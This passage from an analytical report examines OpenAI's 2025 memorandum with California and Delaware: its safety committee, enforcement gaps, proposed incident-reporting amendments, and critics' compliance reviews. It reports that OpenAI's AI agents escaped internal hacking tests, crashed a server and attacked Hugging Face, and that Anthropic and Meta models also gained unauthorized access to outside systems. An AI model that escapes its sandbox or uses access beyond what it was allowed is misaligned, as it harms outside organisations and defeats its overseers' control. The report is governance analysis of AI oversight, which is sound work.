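These differences affect how much of the earlier settlements a negotiator can copy. The agreements kept Toyota's monitor and Boeing's consultant away from engineering decisions so they would not displace the regulators. The same limit in an AI decree could leave nobody outside the company to review a sandbox, so the technical committee would have to examine the engineering.

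An AI decree also has to preserve evidence for accident investigators. The Boeing door plug landed in a backyard in Oregon, and investigators could examine it for signs of the missing bolts. An AI developer may rebuild the affected server within hours, which could erase the evidence. The decree could allow urgent repairs but require the company to first copy the model, its instructions, the logs and the state of the machines to the committee's storage.

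A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can switch it off for every customer within minutes, which is easier than grounding a fleet of planes or recalling cars, since a recall depends on millions of owners bringing their cars in. Someone still has to decide when it is safe to switch the model back on. The FAA could give airlines a list of inspections for each grounded plane, but the parties to an AI settlement would have to write their own list, preferably before the first accident.

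## Judging an existing agreement: OpenAI's 2025 terms with California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI accepted about 20 terms from California and Delaware, and in return the two states' attorneys general agreed not to oppose its restructuring. The terms gave a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit the power to approve or block the company's safety decisions, including the power to halt a release. Nine months later, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

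### How the two states got a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit based in California. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It later added a business arm under its control. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, explains in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* that the nonprofit form made it hard to raise capital and pay employees in shares.

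In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. This company would have run all of OpenAI's operations, and the nonprofit would have become a separate charity for health, education and science.

Both attorneys general had authority over the plan. The California attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state, even if the charity is incorporated elsewhere. The Delaware attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review in October 2024, when news of the plan first appeared, and hired independent lawyers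 and a financial adviser.

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California groups, wanted the states to move OpenAI's charitable assets to an independent nonprofit. Its model was Blue Cross of California, which gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after moving its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. Nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta in April 2025. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) that they had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

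OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it had changed its plan and that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company. The Delaware Department of Justice credits this change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. It was probably their biggest achievement, and it came before either had signed anything. An independent charity would have had fewer conflicts of interest, but no power over releases unless it also controlled the company.

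### Two documents with different legal force

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on October 27. Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection the next day. The notes to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) show that the two texts largely match. Not For Private Gain is a group of lawyers and AI safety advocates that had opposed the original plan.

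The memorandum has the form of a contract. Both sides signed it, the San Francisco Superior Court hears any disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. But no judge has adopted it, so California would have to sue and prove a breach before a court could order OpenAI to comply.

Delaware's document takes the form of a decision by Attorney General Jennings, who made OpenAI's commitments a condition of it. The Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) calls the result a settlement, but that doesn't make it a contract. If OpenAI broke a condition, Jennings could argue that her decision no longer stood, or sue the nonprofit's directors for betraying its mission. It is less clear that she could ask a court to enforce the condition itself.

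Both states would struggle to withdraw their consent. California's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having disclosed every material fact. In May 2026 a member of EyesOnOpenAI said there was growing evidence that the company had withheld material facts, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Even if Bonta could prove that, a judge would hesitate to unwind a restructuring after investors had relied on it.

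The memorandum also has a gap like the one that let Greyhound buy Armour. Its only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit. The company that trains and tests the models, OpenAI Group PBC, filed its certificate of incorporation the day after the signing. California could argue that the company is bound anyway, because the opening sentence defines "OpenAI" to include the nonprofit's subsidiaries. But many of the terms are worded as the nonprofit's promises about what another company will do. California could have avoided the question by having the new company sign too.

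The memorandum preserves more of the state's legal rights than many settlements do. Facebook's $5 billion deal, for example, released its executives from liability for past violations, whereas California reserved all its rights and agreed that the memorandum would not affect any other litigation.

### What the safety terms require

Paragraph 8 requires the company's charter to include a rule that directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues, so they must disregard what a decision would earn or cost shareholders. At an ordinary public benefit corporation, directors could weigh safety against profit.

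This rule would be hard to enforce. A director who wants an early release can say that the model will benefit people sooner, and a court would need meeting minutes or messages to show that money was the real reason. The rule also covers only directors, while engineers make most decisions about a test.

Paragraphs 9 to 11 concern the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. The committee reviews safety practices in the development and release of models, and it has an "effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. It can require safeguards or halt a release even when a model is within the company's risk limits.

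But the memorandum doesn't specify when the committee must use these powers. Two documents that define them are not public: a September 2024 board resolution, and the contract between the nonprofit and the company, which OpenAI had to give to the attorney general.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, may not sit on the company's board. He can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The other committee members may serve on both boards. Paragraph 14 required that, within a year, one more director serve only on the nonprofit's board.

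This overlap weakens the nonprofit's control because directors who sit on both boards supervise themselves. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, but it shares the power to remove them. Not For Private Gain notes that other shareholders can, by a two-thirds vote, dismiss up to a third of the board in any 12-month period.

The nonprofit also has a financial interest in growth. It received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and will get more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this reward could bias the committee toward releasing models quickly.

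The attorney general's office can meet senior company staff every quarter and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year, under paragraph 18. Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to any of four changes:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that weakens the nonprofit's special voting shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

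The attorney general gets a warning but no veto, and would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

### What the memorandum leaves out

The memorandum has no measurable safety duty, no deadline for reporting incidents, no outside monitor and no schedule of penalties. The table shows the closest term in the memorandum to each of these.

| Missing term | Closest term in the memorandum | Why it falls short |
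|---|---|---|
| Measurable safety duty | OpenAI will continue to reduce risks to teens and others (paragraph 12) | No required level of safety |
| Incident reports | Quarterly meetings, with "timely information" about operations (paragraph 18) | An incident could be three months old before the state hears of it |
| Outside monitor | Experts for the attorney general, at the nonprofit's expense (paragraph 20) | They may review only the changes listed in paragraph 19 |
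| Penalty schedule | Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court (paragraph 24) | The state must prove a breach and then argue over the remedy |

Because of the limit in paragraph 20, California can have OpenAI pay for an expert to study a merger but not a sandbox.

The committee has no guaranteed staff either. Paragraph 13 requires the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, but it doesn't mention the committee. If the company and the nonprofit disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. Most of that board's members also sit on the company's board, which weakens this right.

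A short amendment could connect the committee to what happens in the company's tests. It uses the earlier definition of an escape, and the numbers are invented:

1. The company shall tell every member of the Safety and Security Committee about an escape within 24 hours after anyone at the company first records a sign of it.
2. Within the next 72 hours, the committee shall decide whether the tests may continue. It shall send its written reasons to both attorneys general.
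3. The company shall pay for at least ten full-time technical staff, whom only the committee may hire or dismiss.

According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the hacking test on June 27, 2026, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". Under the first two paragraphs, the committee itself would have had to decide whether to stop the test by July 1, eight days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

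### The first year

The committee has slowed some releases. Kolter testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury rejected (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also said its requests for more data had delayed other models and nobody had pushed back.

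This is the best public evidence that the committee acts, but the quoted testimony doesn't date the two requests. The committee already existed in 2024, so one or both requests may have come before the memorandum. There is no public example of the committee stopping a release altogether.

The nonprofit appears to have few resources for overseeing the company. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any of them supported oversight of the company, and the nonprofit still had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. His description is hard to reconcile with paragraph 9, which gives the nonprofit's committee the final say.

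It is unknown whether anyone told the committee about the June warning or the earlier escapes. Agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the hacking tests on July 7. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee the company's investigation of the attack, so the committee may have to examine its own role.

The committee's next big decision concerned Astra, a model that OpenAI had classed as having "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI had not yet specified in its Preparedness Framework which safeguards such a model needed, but it announced in August that it would update the framework and slow its training in the meantime. It released Astra in early September. The committee has the final say on such releases, but its reasons in this case are not public.

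Days later the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped develop a standard method for training language models while at OpenAI. He serves on the committee but not on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His subjective estimates of that risk were 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He added that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

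Christiano joined seven weeks before the deadline for a second nonprofit-only director. California's text requires "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read strictly, "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, which would exclude him. Delaware's summary requires only that two directors not serve on the company's board, and neither state seems to have objected.

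The company must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year. It had not published one by September, but the first was not due until around the end of October.

### How critics grade OpenAI

In September, before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain checked 20 of the memorandum's terms against public information.

| Group's finding | Number of terms |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
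| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 |

The group did not find a clear breach. The eight presumptions are more revealing, because they cover matters that outsiders mostly can't check, such as whether the required meetings take place. On paragraph 8, one of the potential breaches, the group cites the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to doubt compliance. That evidence is weak, because the attack doesn't show what the directors considered, or even that they knew about the tests. The group has a better case on resources, because the lack of visible staff bears directly on that term.

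The *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the deal, is harsher and less careful. It appears to come from EyesOnOpenAI, since it quotes the coalition's letter to Bonta as its own. It is an advocacy document, and several of its claims don't match the sources:

| Claim | What the sources show |
|---|---|
| OpenAI met the minimum for nonprofit control, at the last minute | Two of the nonprofit's 11 directors now serve only there, as the terms require, but the second joined seven weeks early |
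| OpenAI removed safety from its mission | Its public wording doesn't mention safety, but no change to its legal mission since the deal is known |
| OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since restructuring | The report card also dates these closures to "roughly two years", and two of them came in 2024, before the deal |
| The memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff its safety committee | Paragraph 13 requires the company to support the nonprofit, and it doesn't mention the committee |

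The second claim matters most, because a change of mission would require notice to both states. OpenAI (2026) states its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Delaware's press release includes "safe development and distribution" in its description of the mission. But the memorandum protects the text in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI, rated the company compliant on this term.

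The report card's criticism about conflicts of interest is better supported. It cites OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, made about two months after the memorandum, and says that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, personally held Cerebras shares. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the board decide who qualifies. A director with a large outside financial interest could therefore count as independent if the other directors agreed.

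*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a separate complaint by the Midas Project, which alleges that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. If true, this could violate SB 53, a California law, but the memorandum contains no such promise.

OpenAI does not seem to have answered the report card point by point. It did not respond when CalMatters asked in 2025 how it would keep the nonprofit independent, or when TechCrunch asked in 2026 for Kolter's view of its safety practices after the escapes. It has mainly answered by promising new safeguards. It also wrote to California's governor, according to the report card, in support of stronger rules, including independent audits and shutdown controls, neither of which the memorandum requires.

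The attorneys general defended the deal when they announced it. California Attorney General Bonta said it would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" and promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI. Delaware Attorney General Jennings said the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security". A year later, in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice accused the company of "unsafe experiments".

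### Why California sued under other laws

California's November suit, brought under consumer and nuisance law, does not claim breach of the memorandum, and the complaint's introduction does not mention the agreement. But the suit names the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, as a defendant, so the state is suing the body it had relied on to supervise the company.

The choice of claims makes sense. Paragraph 8 would require Bonta to prove what directors were thinking. Paragraph 11 gives the committee a power, which would be hard to interpret as a duty. Consumer law also offers civil penalties, which the memorandum lacks. He could still try to add a claim under the memorandum later, perhaps if the company's records showed that directors had kept a dangerous test running to meet a commercial deadline.

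The California Attorney General's complaint also uses as evidence the warning from Christiano, whom the memorandum helped bring onto the board. The complaint attributes to "current and former employees" a sentence about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" that matches his statement word for word.

### The five tests

| Test | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a claim? | Yes, in 2025 | OpenAI needed both states not to oppose its restructuring, but lost that reason to bargain once the deal closed |
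| Can the duty be written? | Partly | A judge can check who sits on which board, but not easily whether directors considered only the mission |
| Can compliance be seen? | Mostly not | Not For Private Gain had to presume compliance on 8 of 20 terms |
| Does a breach hurt? | Not by itself | California must first win in court, and the parties agreed on no penalty |
| Does the order last and reach far enough? | Partly | It has no end date, but the two sides can end it without a judge, and it covers only OpenAI |

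The fifth result depends on politics as well as law. A later California attorney general could agree with OpenAI to end the memorandum as quickly as the FTC released Rytr, without anyone else's consent. Delaware's separate terms offer some protection, because California can't waive them.

### Two ways to read the agreement

Both attorneys general presented the agreement as a safety measure, and on one reading it failed. The committee could require safeguards during development as well as before a release, yet OpenAI's agents spent weeks escaping from their tests, and as far as anyone outside knows, the committee did nothing to stop them. This doesn't show that the agreement made no difference. Anthropic and Meta, which had no such agreement, also reported that their models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the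 most serious.

On the other reading, the agreement was only about who governs OpenAI. The states' power came from charity law, and none of the memorandum's 28 paragraphs covers how the company should build a sandbox. The right comparison is then OpenAI's December 2024 plan, which would have given the nonprofit no role in safety. By that standard the states did well, since they kept a committee that can block releases and has apparently delayed two.

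The second reading fits the text better, but the agreement is still open to some criticism, because good governance also requires that bad news reach the people with the power to act. If nobody told the committee about the June warning, its approval right was useless when it mattered most. If somebody did, the committee let the tests resume on July 7 anyway, and paragraph 8 gives grounds to ask why. The committee's minutes from May to July 2026 would probably show which happened, and California could demand them in its lawsuit.
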